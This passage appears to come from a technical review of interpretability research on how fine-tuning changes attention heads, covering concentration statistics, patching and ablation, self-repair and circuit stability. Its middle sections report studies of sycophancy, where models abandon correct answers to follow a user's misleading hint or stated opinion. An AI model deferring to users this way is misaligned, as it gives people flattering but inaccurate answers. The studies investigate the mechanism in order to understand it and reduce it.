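Multiplying every score by the same factor leaves all three statistics unchanged, so the general shrinkage of gradients after fine-tuning doesn't affect them. For the same reason, the statistics can't show whether the heads became more or less active overall.

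### Three models on seven tasks

Zhao and colleagues applied these statistics to Llama3-8B, Gemma-7B and the older OPT-6.7B. They used seven datasets: GSM8K (school maths), MATH (harder maths), the Python part of CodeSearchNet, SGSM (maths problems that the model solves by writing code), and three tests of reasoning about ordinary text, HellaSwag, Winogrande and ARC. Within each experiment they trained on the same number of examples from every dataset, the number being that of the smallest, so that a task with more data would not show a larger change for that reason alone. The concentration of the scores fell in every model:

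| Model | Gini, before → after | Coefficient of variation | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 0.50 → 0.33 | 1.19 → 0.71 | 95.4 → 39.6 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.48 → 0.38 | 1.71 → 1.23 | 241.0 → 130.8 |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.42 → 0.38 | 1.06 → 0.82 | 50.7 → 24.2 |

Zhao and colleagues treat a Gini coefficient above 0.4, a coefficient of variation above 1 and a kurtosis above 3 as signs that a few heads dominate. All three base models exceed all three thresholds. After fine-tuning, none has a Gini coefficient above 0.4, and only Gemma-7B has a coefficient of variation above 1. The kurtosis stays far above 3, which is the main support for their statement that "only a few heads play a significant role" even after training.

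The kurtosis sets a minimum for the top head's score, because the largest distance from the mean, in standard deviations, is at least the square root of the kurtosis. For Gemma-7B before fine-tuning, that minimum distance is about 15.5 standard deviations, and each standard deviation is 1.71 times the mean. If the published figures describe a typical task, the top head therefore scores at least 27 times the average. After fine-tuning, it scores at least 15 times the average and, by a similar calculation, no more than about 20 times. Gemma-7B has 448 heads, so the top head then holds only 3–5% of the total score. A few heads do stand out in the fine-tuned model, but the others together account for far more of the total.

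The Gini threshold of 0.4 is a weak test because if head scores were just normally distributed noise around zero, their absolute values would have a Gini coefficient of 0.41. The coefficient also assumes that scores are not negative. When positive and negative scores nearly cancel, the denominator is close to zero and the coefficient can be far above one. Zhao and colleagues' coefficients of 0.33 to 0.50 suggest that they used absolute values at some stage, although their printed formula averages signed scores.

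Zhao and colleagues infer from the falling concentration of scores that fine-tuning adapts a model by raising the activation levels of its heads. The statistics don't support this inference, because scores become more even whether low ones rise or high ones fall, and the total didn't change in the four-head example. There is some reason to expect high scores to fall, since a large signed score reflects a need for adjustment that training then meets. The scores could then even out without the model relying on more heads. Reporting the total or median score before and after training, along with the model's average confidence, would help distinguish these cases.

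*Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) found much less change using different measures. It recorded properties such as how much attention each head gives to the first token and how large its average output is, in OLMo-2 models after supervised fine-tuning and after two further stages of training on preferences and rewards. On every measure, the fine-tuned models' distributions were closest to that of their own base model. However, both this method and the Gini coefficient describe whole distributions, so neither would detect two heads exchanging roles during training.

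### Similarity between tasks

To compare tasks, Zhao and colleagues used the Pearson correlation between their head scores, which is 1 when the two sets of scores rise and fall in exact proportion. In all three models, the correlations were lower after fine-tuning than before. The tasks also separated into two groups, one with maths and code and the other with the three text reasoning tasks. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the patterns had become more task-specific.

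The grouping seems sensible, since SGSM needs both maths and code, but it may depend on the datasets. *ALPS* (2025), which selects heads for efficient fine-tuning, compared the 10% of heads it ranked highest for general, maths and code tasks. The general and code tasks shared many heads, while maths was more distinct. A likely reason is that the code datasets contained long instructions in ordinary English. The grouping by Zhao and colleagues is open to a similar doubt, because HellaSwag, Winogrande and ARC require the model to choose from a few options, whereas maths and code require long written answers. The two groups might therefore differ in format as much as in the kind of reasoning.

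The fall in the correlations could also have other explanations. Before fine-tuning, one model produces all seven patterns. Afterwards, each pattern comes from a separate model trained on its own task, so the patterns can differ simply because the weights do. To separate this effect from task-specific changes, one could score every fine-tuned model on every task. If training on maths strengthens particular heads for maths only, the maths-trained model should show the new pattern on maths problems but not on Winogrande. If it shows the same shift on both, the training has changed the model in a general way.

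Noise would lower the correlations too. Suppose the true correlation between two tasks is 0.9 both before and after fine-tuning. If noise makes up 5% of the variance in each pattern before training, the measured correlation will be about 0.86. Signed scores move towards zero as training converges, so noise may make up a larger share afterwards. If that share is 30%, the measured correlation will fall to 0.63. Comparing two patterns for the same task, from separate training runs and separate test examples, would show how much of the fall is due to noise.

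### More even and more selective

Taken together, the results look contradictory. "Selective activation" suggests that fine-tuning concentrates a task on a few heads, yet the scores became more even. There is no contradiction if "selective" refers to differences between tasks. Suppose that the four-head model had the same pattern for a text task as for maths before training, and that the two then diverged:

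| Pattern | Head 1 | Head 2 | Head 3 | Head 4 | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, before | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Text, before | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Maths, after | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Text, after | 6 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.33 |

Concentration has fallen in both tasks, and the correlation between their head scores has dropped from 1 to 0.71. The base model relied mostly on head 1 for both tasks. After fine-tuning, head 2 contributes more to maths and head 4 more to text. But if the text scores had also changed to 6, 3, 2 and 1, the Gini coefficients would be the same and the correlation would have stayed at 1. Concentration statistics therefore provide no evidence about whether heads are task-specific.

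Head 1 still has the highest score on both tasks, so a high score alone doesn't mark a head as task-specific. Li, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *CASS*, found this problem while developing a method for merging fine-tuned models. Many heads were active on every task, so the size of a head's contribution didn't reliably show which task it was specific to. They instead scored each head by how far its contribution to a task differed from its average over all tasks. By that measure, head 1 scores zero, while head 2 is 50% above its average on maths and 50% below it on text. For the neurons in MLP layers, the size of the contribution worked well enough. In a middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the most active fifth of the neurons hardly overlapped between coding, maths, safety and instruction following.

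The results of Zhao and colleagues are compatible with selective activation in this sense, and the falling correlations are some evidence for it. The results don't show how many heads are specific to a task, or whether the model needs those heads to perform the task. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore in detail how the activation levels of individual heads affect performance.

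### Where the changes occur

In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) examined whether the parts of a model that fine-tuning changes most are also the parts the task depends on, measuring change and dependence separately. They fully fine-tuned GPT-2 small, Qwen2-0.5B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-2-7B on six datasets, two each for classifying the sentiment of reviews, answering questions about a passage, and translating English into French.

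As their measure of change, they compared each head's attention weights in the two models using KL divergence. For a token $i$ that reads from tokens $j$, this is

$$\sum_j A^{\text{base}}_{ij}\,\log\frac{A^{\text{base}}_{ij}}{A^{\text{tuned}}_{ij}}$$

A head whose weights change from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.9 and 0.1 gets a value of about 0.51. Li, Sen and colleagues averaged the values over tokens and texts, and then over the heads in each layer.

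To measure importance, they ran EAP on the fine-tuned model, kept the 400 highest-scoring edges and added up the scores in each layer. The corrupted prompts hid the words that carried the sentiment, the answer within the passage, or the whole English sentence. Replacing the mask with other filler words gave similar edge rankings on GPT-2 small, with correlations of 0.71–0.72.

They also checked the selected edges by intervention. In the settings they tested, keeping only the 400 edges preserved at least 90% of the model's performance. Patching those edges with values from the corrupted prompt lowered performance by 79–86%, compared with 44–67% for 400 random edges. The selected edges matter more than random ones, but the large effect of patching random edges shows that this intervention easily disrupts a model.

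Importance was concentrated in a few layers, and many layers contributed almost nothing. Li, Sen and colleagues summarise the spread with a normalised entropy, which is 1 when all layers have equal shares and 0 when one layer has everything. The entropy ranged from 0.40 to 0.74 for EAP importance and was consistently higher for changes in attention weights. They describe the relation between importance and weight change as weak, and the layers whose attention weights changed most were not necessarily the most important.

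Changes in the residual stream followed a different pattern again, with the two models' internal vectors differing most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. Li, Sen and colleagues also converted the residual stream at each layer directly into a prediction to see how early the right answer became readable. In both the base and fine-tuned models, it became readable in the later layers, where most of the improvement from fine-tuning also appeared.

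Some mismatch is expected because of how the measures are defined. KL divergence counts every shift in attention, including a shift between two tokens that would contribute the same vector, which leaves the head's output unchanged. Training can also change $W_V$ and $W_O$ so that a head carries different information from the same tokens while the divergence in its attention weights is zero. The importance totals also include MLP layers, which have no attention weights. Finally, averaging over a layer's heads can hide a large change in one important head if most of the others changed little.

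### Shared components and damage to other tasks

Li, Sen and colleagues then tested how training a model on one task affects its performance on another. For each of 24 pairs of dissimilar tasks, such as sentiment classification followed by translation, they counted how many of the 400 most important edges the tasks shared. Training on the first task generally lowered performance on the second, and in every model the drop tended to be larger when the tasks shared more edges.

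In Qwen2-0.5B, two datasets for the same kind of task shared 34–40% of their edges, and training on one usually improved performance on the other. Dissimilar tasks shared almost the same range, 28–42%, but training on one usually harmed performance on the other. Shared components are therefore not a reliable sign that tasks will help each other. Their role in each task seems to matter more than their number. If sentiment classification and translation both depend on an edge, adjusting it for short labels could make it work less well for French sentences.

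To test whether the shared components cause the damage, Li, Sen and colleagues froze them and trained only the rest of the model on the first task. Performance on the second task was 2% to 84% better than after ordinary fine-tuning in all nine combinations they report for Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2-0.5B. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, but freezing any large part of a model limits how much training can change it. A control that froze an equal number of components outside the overlap would show how much of the gain depends on which components are frozen. The comparison also omits performance on the first task, so it is unclear how much freezing impaired learning of that task.

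Li, Sen and colleagues found one link between a known type of head and the kind of task. Induction heads, which copy from earlier in the text, made up at most 17% of the important heads, but in three of the four models their share was highest for question answering, where the answer usually has to come from the passage.

### Heads that changed and heads that matter

Comparing the same head in two models shows whether it changed, but testing whether it matters requires removing or replacing it within one model. A head that matters a great deal but has barely changed fits the reuse explanation best, because the fine-tuned model is using something that pretraining had already built. Ranking heads by how much they changed would miss such a head, and would rank highly a head that drifted during training without affecting the task.

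For whole layers, a high score on one measure can even go with a low score on the other. In *What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?*, Abbes, Islah and colleagues (2026) define a layer's necessity as the rise in the base model's loss when they bypass the layer, and its plasticity as the size of the change that fine-tuning makes to its weights. The two rankings were negatively correlated in every transformer they tested with up to 14 billion parameters. Early layers were the most necessary, and late layers changed the most. The correlation was negative with both full fine-tuning and LoRA, and it weakened but did not disappear when they left out the first layer, which often has by far the highest necessity. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the correlation was close to zero.

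Abbes and colleagues attribute the pattern to the layers' positions. Later layers all build on an early layer's output, so bypassing an early layer does wide damage, while a late layer can alter the model's answer directly without disturbing much else. In models based on Mamba, an architecture that replaces attention with a running memory, the layers that changed most tended to be among the more necessary ones, so the opposition isn't built into the measures.

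The layers that change most during fine-tuning are not necessarily the best ones to train. Zhao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found in *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* that the attention matrices of OLMo2-13B changed about twice as much in the last layer as in the early ones. They also divided the layers of several OLMo2 models into five blocks and trained LoRA on selected blocks, keeping the number of trainable parameters nearly constant. In OLMo2-7B, training one of the three middle blocks gave 37.5% on GSM8K, compared with 28% for training all layers. In the 1B model, training only the last block gave 13.5%, compared with 19% for all layers. Large changes near the output may partly reflect how strongly the training signal acts there, rather than a need for those layers to change.

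Comparisons of individual heads are rarer. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions and looked for the heads responsible for its answers before and after fine-tuning. For each head, they learned a mask value between zero and one that sets how far the head's output can be replaced by its output on an altered question, with a penalty for using many heads. They also measured each head's necessity as the drop in the answer's log probability when they disrupted that head. Necessity was only weakly correlated with how much the mask value changed in fine-tuning (−0.125, not statistically significant). So averaging over layers does not fully explain the weak link between change and importance.

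In this experiment, fine-tuning reduced the circuit from 297 heads to about 265, whereas the head scores reported by Zhao and colleagues became more even. These are different measures, since the first counts the heads that pass a learned cut-off and the second describes how a gradient is spread over all heads. The circuits are also large enough to overlap substantially by chance. Across their comparisons, Rojas Nunez and colleagues report that the fine-tuned model kept 52–59% of the heads in the base circuit. The new circuit contains 46% of all the model's heads, so a random selection of that size would keep about 46% of the base circuit. Because the margin is so small, part of the apparent change may come from the way the masks settle in each run, which would also weaken any correlation with importance.

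## Confirming a head's role by intervening on it

Head scores and circuits suggest which heads a task relies on. To confirm a head's role, researchers change the head or what it reads and check whether the model's behaviour changes as expected. A large effect supports a different conclusion for each kind of intervention:

| Intervention | What the researcher does | What a large effect suggests |
|---|---|---|
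| Zero or mean ablation | Replaces the head's output with zeros or its average | The model relies on something the head contributes |
| Patching within a model | Inserts the head's output from another prompt | The head carries information that differs between the two prompts |
| Patching between models | Inserts the base model's output into the tuned model on the same prompt, or the reverse | The difference between the models passes through this output |
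| Copying weights | Gives the head in one model the weights it has in the other | The difference lies in the head's own weights |
| Swapping attention weights | Makes heads in one model read from the same tokens as in the other | The difference depends on where the heads read from |
| Scaling | Multiplies the head's output, or its attention to chosen tokens | The behaviour depends on how strongly the head acts or reads |

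A head's output may differ after fine-tuning only because earlier layers now give it different inputs, so patching between models doesn't show that fine-tuning changed the head itself. Copying the head's weights distinguishes a changed head from changed inputs, because the copied head still gets its inputs from the model that receives it.

### Choosing a replacement

Mean ablation keeps whatever a head contributes on every input and removes only what varies. A head that always adds the same vector can therefore look essential under zero ablation and irrelevant under mean ablation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports the objection that even an average may be a vector that no real prompt produces. Patching uses real outputs, but it misses heads that have the same effect on both prompts. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models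 that score answers, recommends zero ablation only when there is no natural pair of prompts.

Zero ablation can also distort the result through normalisation. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division amplifies what remains. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for one head in Pythia-160M, a small open model, on the tokens where the head helped most. Zero ablation caused the amplification on all of these tokens, compared with 91% when they instead replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had been helping.

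### Necessity and sufficiency

Patching can run in two directions, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising and denoising. Noising inserts a head's corrupted output into the clean run to test whether the clean output is necessary for the right answer. Denoising inserts the clean output into the corrupted run to test whether it is sufficient to restore the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

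Suppose a model needs both head A and head B to answer correctly. Corrupting either head makes the answer wrong, so noising finds both. Denoising them one at a time misses both, because restoring just one doesn't recover the correct answer. If either head is enough by itself, only denoising finds them.

A late head can also be sufficient to restore the answer even if earlier heads did the essential processing, because the inserted clean output already reflects clean versions of all the earlier heads. Denoising can also make damage look like partial recovery when researchers measure the logit difference. On the corrupted prompt the model favours the wrong answer, so a patch that merely damages the model lowers that answer's logit. Checking each answer's logit separately reveals this.

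Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, studied multiple-choice questions that models answered wrongly after reading a persuasive passage. They made a second version of each passage with the persuasive keywords anonymised. Inserting attention outputs from the anonymised version into the persuasive one made correct answers more likely. Inserting outputs from the persuasive version into the anonymised one made the model more likely to choose the wrong option that the passage argued for. Only a few middle layers had substantial effects in either direction, so the persuasive signal in those layers was largely both necessary and sufficient for the wrong answer.

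### Self-repair

A head can be important even if ablating it has little effect, because later parts of the model may make up for the loss. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found this kind of compensation in a seven-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla completing factual statements. They measured the direct and total effects of each attention layer. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output on another prompt and let all later layers respond.

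For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers of information. When McGrath and colleagues ablated one attention layer, a later one often contributed more than before. Some MLP layers that normally lower the preferred answer's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two changes together made up for about 70% of the loss.

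Only the stronger contribution from a later attention layer replaces what the removed layer contributed. The MLP response can hide a layer's importance even when nothing replaces it. For example, if an attention layer adds 1.0 to the logit and an MLP layer responds by subtracting 0.7, the net contribution is 0.3. Removing the attention layer also removes the MLP's subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3.

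Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for single heads too, in several model families and on ordinary text. In their example, a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, so the rest of the model makes up the other 0.3. They estimate that normalisation could account for about 30% of self-repair. The amount of self-repair varied greatly from token to token, and the rest of the model sometimes more than made up for the loss.

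Self-repair is usually incomplete, and a few heads tend to matter far more than the rest, so single-head ablation can still find many of the important ones. Ablating several heads together helps find heads that back each other up, and comparing direct and total effects shows how much the rest of the model compensates. Self-repair also complicates comparisons between a base model and its fine-tuned version. If fine-tuning strengthens a backup head, ablating the main head will do less damage in the tuned model, even if the main head functions the same way in both.

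### Eight heads and a misleading hint

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, combine most of these interventions in a study of misleading hints. Their models answer a multiple-choice question correctly, then switch to a wrong option when the prompt hints at it. The hint can be a user's remark such as "I think the answer is B", an earlier answer falsely attributed to the model, an irrelevant fact about the wrong option, or a worked example that gives the same question a wrong label.

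Gupta and colleagues took each head's output on the prompt without the hint and inserted it into the run with the hint, at the last token before the answer. They counted a switch as reversed only if the model returned to the right answer. After ranking the heads by how many switches each reversed alone, they patched the top eight together on held-out switches. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads, this reversed 92% of the switches, compared with 85% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 69% in Gemma-2-9B.

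Random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%, so the result depends on which heads are disturbed. Testing on held-out switches guards against choosing heads that happened to work on a particular sample, although in Llama two of every ten switches had also been used to select the heads. The effect was spread across more heads in Qwen-2.5-14B, where eight heads reversed 44% and sixteen reversed 58%.

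The different types of hint rely largely on the same heads, rather than each using separate heads within the set of eight. Gupta and colleagues tested this in two models by choosing heads with three types of hint and patching them on the fourth. Patching still reversed 81–98% of switches in Llama and 60–75% in Gemma-2-9B.

These tests don't show whether the heads carry the hint or just choose the answer letter. In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun and colleagues found that a head at the same position in Llama-3-8B, the predecessor of Llama-3.1, copies whichever option it reads from. Patching only its attention weights raised the probability of the correct answer by 42 percentage points, compared with 47 for patching its full output. Persuasion therefore affects this head mostly by changing where it reads from. Such a head is more specific to multiple-choice questions than to hints.

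Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, used a control to separate heads that respond to a user's opinion from heads that retrieve the answer. They patched activations from a plain question into two altered versions, one with a user's wrong opinion added and one with the labels of two options swapped, so that the correct answer had a different letter. Both changes alter the letter the model gives. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, heads from layer 17 onwards affected the answer in both versions, which suggests that they retrieve the answer. Some heads in earlier layers affected it only when there was an opinion. Ablating a few of these made the model agree with wrong opinions much less often and barely reduced its accuracy on plain questions. Any claim that a head is specific to one behaviour requires this kind of check on performance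 without the opinion.

Gupta and colleagues also tried mean ablation on one head at a time. In four of the five models they tested, ablating the best of 40–50 heads reduced switching by at most 0.01 more than ablating a random head. Self-repair could explain this, but what replaces the head's output probably matters too. Mean ablation removes a head's support for the wrong option, while patching from the prompt without the hint also restores its support for the right one. Chen and colleagues did find substantial effects from ablating single heads, perhaps because they chose early heads that carry the opinion.

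### Copying the base model's weights

Patching within the tuned model locates the hint's effect but doesn't show whether fine-tuning created it. Gupta and colleagues therefore copied the base model's query and output weights ($W_Q$ and $W_O$) for six influential heads into Tulu-3-8B-SFT. Other researchers made this openly documented model by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B on 939,000 examples. If fine-tuning had built hint-following into these weights, restoring the base model's weights should have weakened it.

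The share of test questions on which the model chose the hinted option barely changed after the intervention, going from 80% to 81–82%. Replacing the key and value weights in Tulu, or a whole attention layer, also made little difference. In Gemma-2-2b, the share fell from 100% to 95–99%.

As a positive control for the null result, Gupta and colleagues copied the first twelve layers of the SFT model into the base model. This raised the share from 21% to 90%, so transplanted weights can change this behaviour. But twelve whole layers are a much larger transplant than six heads, so the control doesn't show how small an effect the head test could have detected.

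The result supports only the conclusion that the difference between the base and tuned models doesn't lie mainly in the copied weights of these heads. Fine-tuning may still have changed what the heads receive from earlier layers. The natural companion test would be to copy the tuned heads into the base model. But in chat format, which marks user and assistant turns, the Llama base model answered only 3% of the questions correctly without the hint, leaving too few correct answers to test whether the hint makes the model abandon them.

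This also makes comparisons between base and tuned models misleading. On questions that both models answered correctly without the hint, the Llama base model never switched its answer in chat format, while the tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct switched on 48%. In plain text, which both models could process, the apparent effect of fine-tuning reversed, with the base model switching on 75% and the tuned model on 58%.

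### Two hundred generic examples

Following hints is useful for testing the reuse explanation because fine-tuning can bring it out without any examples of it. Gupta and colleagues trained the Llama-3.1-8B base model with LoRA for two passes (50 update steps) over about 200 generic assistant examples that contained no hints. In chat format, the resulting models chose the hinted option on 86–94% of the test questions, compared with 80% for the model trained on the full 939,000 examples.

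The range comes from three random samples of 200 examples, so the result doesn't depend on one lucky sample. Training on 200 coding examples also gave 81–91%, which suggests the content of the conversations mattered little. Gemma-2-2b showed a similar effect.

To test whether the same heads were responsible, the team patched the eight heads they had found in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Patching them reversed 54–73% of the switches in the models trained on generic examples and 37–58% in those trained on code, while patching random sets of heads reversed at most 4%. The results suggest that much of the new behaviour depends on heads that the fully tuned model also uses. These heads may still have changed during training, because LoRA trained additions to all the attention and MLP matrices.

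Tuning on 200 examples also didn't reproduce the full SFT model's accuracy. Without hints, the briefly tuned models answered 48–54% of the questions correctly, compared with 73% for the full model. The headline figures count every hinted prompt on which the model chose the hinted option, including questions it couldn't answer correctly without the hint. A model may follow hints more readily on those questions, so lower accuracy may have raised the briefly tuned models' figures. The patching results avoid this problem because they use only questions the model answered correctly without the hint.

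In the first of two experiments that left the base model's weights unchanged, Gupta and colleagues placed eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question. On questions where a tuned model had switched, the base model chose the hinted option 69% of the time, up from 22%. Patching six heads reversed 53% of the switches these turns caused, compared with at most 7% for random sets of heads. This is more direct evidence that the heads existed before fine-tuning.

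On a separate set of questions, the turns had this effect only when the text included the markers for user and assistant. On 41 questions that the model answered correctly with both versions, it switched its answer on 46% after the marked dialogue and on none after the same text without markers. The researchers had not planned this comparison in advance.

In the second experiment, they computed the average difference between the SFT and base models' residual streams at layer 12, using prompts without hints. Adding this vector to the base model at the last token raised the share of hinted answers from 18% to 87%, compared with 78% for the SFT model on the same questions. A random vector of similar size left the share at 18%, which rules out a general effect of disturbing the residual stream. Accuracy without hints was again lower, at 40% compared with 79%. They computed the vectors from separate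 test items, but 45 of the 120 items used for testing shared a question with those items.

### Swapping attention weights between checkpoints

Developers often continue training after SFT. In the Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 pipelines, the next stage trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers (direct preference optimization, or DPO). Reinforcement learning (RL) then rewards answers that a program can check. Gupta and colleagues measured how much a hint raises the probability of the wrong option. This effect was larger after RL than after DPO in 12 of 13 comparisons, and 11 of those increases were statistically significant.

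To find out what had changed, they ran the DPO and RL versions on the same prompt and exchanged their attention weights in six middle layers. Each model kept its own value and output weights. If $S$ is the effect of the hint, the fraction of the difference that a swap moves is

$$M = \frac{S_{\text{swapped}} - S_{\text{own}}}{S_{\text{donor}} - S_{\text{own}}}$$

The donor is the model that supplies the attention weights. For example, the hint might raise the wrong option's probability by 0.40 in the DPO version and by 0.50 in the RL version. If it raises that probability by 0.47 in the DPO version after the swap, $M$ is 0.7. The measured values, for one type of hint, were 0.72 and 0.73 in Tulu-3-8B and 0.61 and 0.62 in OLMo-2-7B. Swaps in both directions worked, and the models' answers to questions without hints stayed correct. Most of the difference between the versions therefore depends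 on which positions the heads in these layers attend to.

The first set of controls gave a less clear result. Gupta and colleagues had decided in advance that swapping the six middle layers should move more than twice as much of the difference as swapping any control set. Tulu failed this test because two random sets moved 63–74%. Both sets contained layer 17, which holds one of the most influential heads and moved 64–68% when swapped alone. Layer 17 comes after the six middle layers, so it probably passes on much of their effect.

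The team then drew 20 new random sets for each pipeline, leaving out layer 17 and the other layers with important heads. Every set moved less than 30%, in both directions. This supports the claim that the effect is concentrated in the middle of the network, but doesn't show that it occurs only in the six layers. The team had also noticed layer 17's role on the same questions it used for these controls, so new questions would be a stronger test. In all, the team reports that its results didn't meet thirteen rules set in advance.

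Attention weights depend on the residual stream as well as on $W_Q$ and $W_K$, so the swap doesn't show which weights RL changed. Replacing only the queries moved 54–57% of the difference in OLMo and 46–50% in Tulu. The shares for queries, keys and values need not add up to 100%, because each test measures the effect of replacing one part alone.

### Scaling attention to the hint

Scaling attention shows how a behaviour changes with the strength of that attention, unlike all-or-nothing tests such as ablation and swapping. In six middle layers of the Llama-3.1-8B base model, prompted in plain text, Gupta and colleagues multiplied the attention to the hint by a factor, then rescaled the attention weights to sum to one. As the factor rose from zero to four, the hint's effect on the wrong option's probability increased at every step, from 0.05 to 0.23, so these layers were already passing on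 the hint's influence before fine-tuning.

Scaling can also show that a plausible head measurement doesn't explain a behaviour. Three heads in each pipeline read more often from the hinted option's letter after RL than after DPO. The team scaled these heads' attention to the hint until each version matched the other on this measure. In Tulu, this didn't move the hint's effect towards the other version's at all, and in OLMo it closed only 36–37% of the gap. The heads' attention partly reflects the option the model is already about to choose, so it can rise along with hint-following without causing it.

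In Gemma-2-2b, cutting attention to the hint by 90% in every layer removed 75% of the wrong answers that misleading hints had added and 76% of the accuracy gained from correct hints. The model uses much the same mechanism to follow both kinds of hint, so weakening it would also make the model worse at using correct hints.

### Free-form answers

Gupta and colleagues found that their heads mattered much less outside multiple choice. When users stated a wrong belief about an open question, patching the heads reversed 15.6% of switches in Gemma-2-2b, compared with at most 7.1% for random sets. In Llama-3.1-8B it reversed 7.1%, barely more than the best random set. The heads that Chen and colleagues identified as carrying the opinion seem more general. Eight of the ten most influential early heads were the same for multiple-choice and free-form questions. When the user asked "Are you sure?" without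 suggesting another answer, the overlap fell to four of ten.

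## Checking that the result is stable

Interventions test the heads on a list, but a different sample of examples, scoring method or fine-tuning run might have produced a different list. The list is therefore an estimate, and researchers need to measure how much it varies before they can say that fine-tuning added or removed a head.

### Putting a range on a list

Suppose the tenth- and eleventh-ranked heads have mean scores of 0.050 and 0.049, each with a standard error of 0.005. If the errors are independent, the two heads will change places in about 44% of new samples. A top-ten list would then often have a different tenth member, even though the model is the same.

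The bootstrap estimates this kind of error from a single test set. From $N$ examples, the researcher draws $N$ with replacement, so some examples appear several times and others not at all. The researcher then recomputes the scores, makes a new list, and repeats the process at least 100 times. The middle 95% of a head's resampled scores gives its range, and the share of lists that include the head shows how stable its inclusion is. For gradient scores, this takes almost no extra compute, because a head's score is an average over examples, so the researcher can save every example's scores once and resample those.

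The Jaccard index measures the overlap between two lists $A$ and $B$ as the number of heads they share divided by the number of different heads they contain together:

$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

Two lists of ten heads that share six contain 14 different heads, so their overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. In a model with 1,024 heads, two random lists of ten would share 0.1 heads on average, and about 90% of such pairs would share none. Two random lists of $k$ heads out of $n$ have an overlap of roughly $k/(2n-k)$, which is 0.005 here. So 0.43 is far above chance, even though four of the ten heads in each list differ.

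Chance overlap is much higher for long lists. If each list contains half the model's heads, two random lists overlap by about 0.33. Differences in length also lower the Jaccard score, so a list of five heads that lies entirely within a list of 20 scores only 0.25.

### How unstable circuits are

Méloux and colleagues traced error from individual prompts to finished circuits. They first computed exact patching scores for every edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts from IOI and Greater-Than, the year-completion task. Even with no approximation error, the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts was often about half its mean. With EAP, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

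A circuit can be unstable even when each edge's average score is precise. If the standard deviation of an edge's score across prompts equals its mean, averaging over 1,000 prompts reduces the standard error to about 3% of the mean. But each edge is either included or excluded, so where many edges score close to the cut-off, even small errors change which ones are included.

To measure this effect, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 bootstrap datasets for each combination of model and task and repeated the whole EAP-IG procedure on each. The mean overlap between pairs of circuits was 0.56 across all combinations, with large differences between them:

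| Model | Greater-Than | IOI | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | not listed | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.66 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.69 |

They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap is above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Only the GPT-2 small circuit for subject–verb agreement met this threshold. Circuits in the instruction-tuned Llama were about as unstable as those in its base model.

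Some of these circuits were tiny, which makes the threshold hard to reach. Depending on the settings, the IOI circuits in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct had between 3 and 12 edges, and two seven-edge circuits that differ in a single edge have an overlap of only 0.75. The IOI circuits also gave a different answer from the full model on about 69% of prompts, so their low overlap is little evidence about the stability of circuits that do reproduce the model's behaviour.

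Circuits were more stable across freshly generated datasets, with a mean overlap of 0.79, than across bootstrap samples. A bootstrap sample should vary about as much as a fresh sample of the same size, so the two kinds of dataset probably differed in size or composition.

The analyst's choices add further variation. For Greater-Than in GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues varied the resampling, scoring method, averaging, replacement and pruning together. Across 330 circuits, the procedure selected only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges at least once. Half of these appeared in at least 10% of the circuits. The paper's text says that only seven appeared in over 80%, but its list of frequencies shows four above 80% and seven above 70%. The small number of selected edges shows that the procedure is far from random, but it doesn't produce the same circuit each time.

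*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) separated the effects of such choices for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. Of 15,840 combinations of published settings, 7,561 produced a circuit, and the median overlap between pairs of circuits was 0.04. That figure overstates the disagreement, because a third of the circuits had only ten edges while others had thousands.

A fairer test is whether circuits of the same size locate the behaviour in the same part of the network (early, middle or late layers). The location differed in 27% of pairs, compared with 38% for random circuits of matching size. Mahale also summarised each circuit in a short statement of where the behaviour lies and how widely it is spread. These statements differed in 73% of pairs. The figure barely changed when both circuits in a pair were based on the same sample of prompts, but it fell to 59% when they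 were based on the same performance measure.

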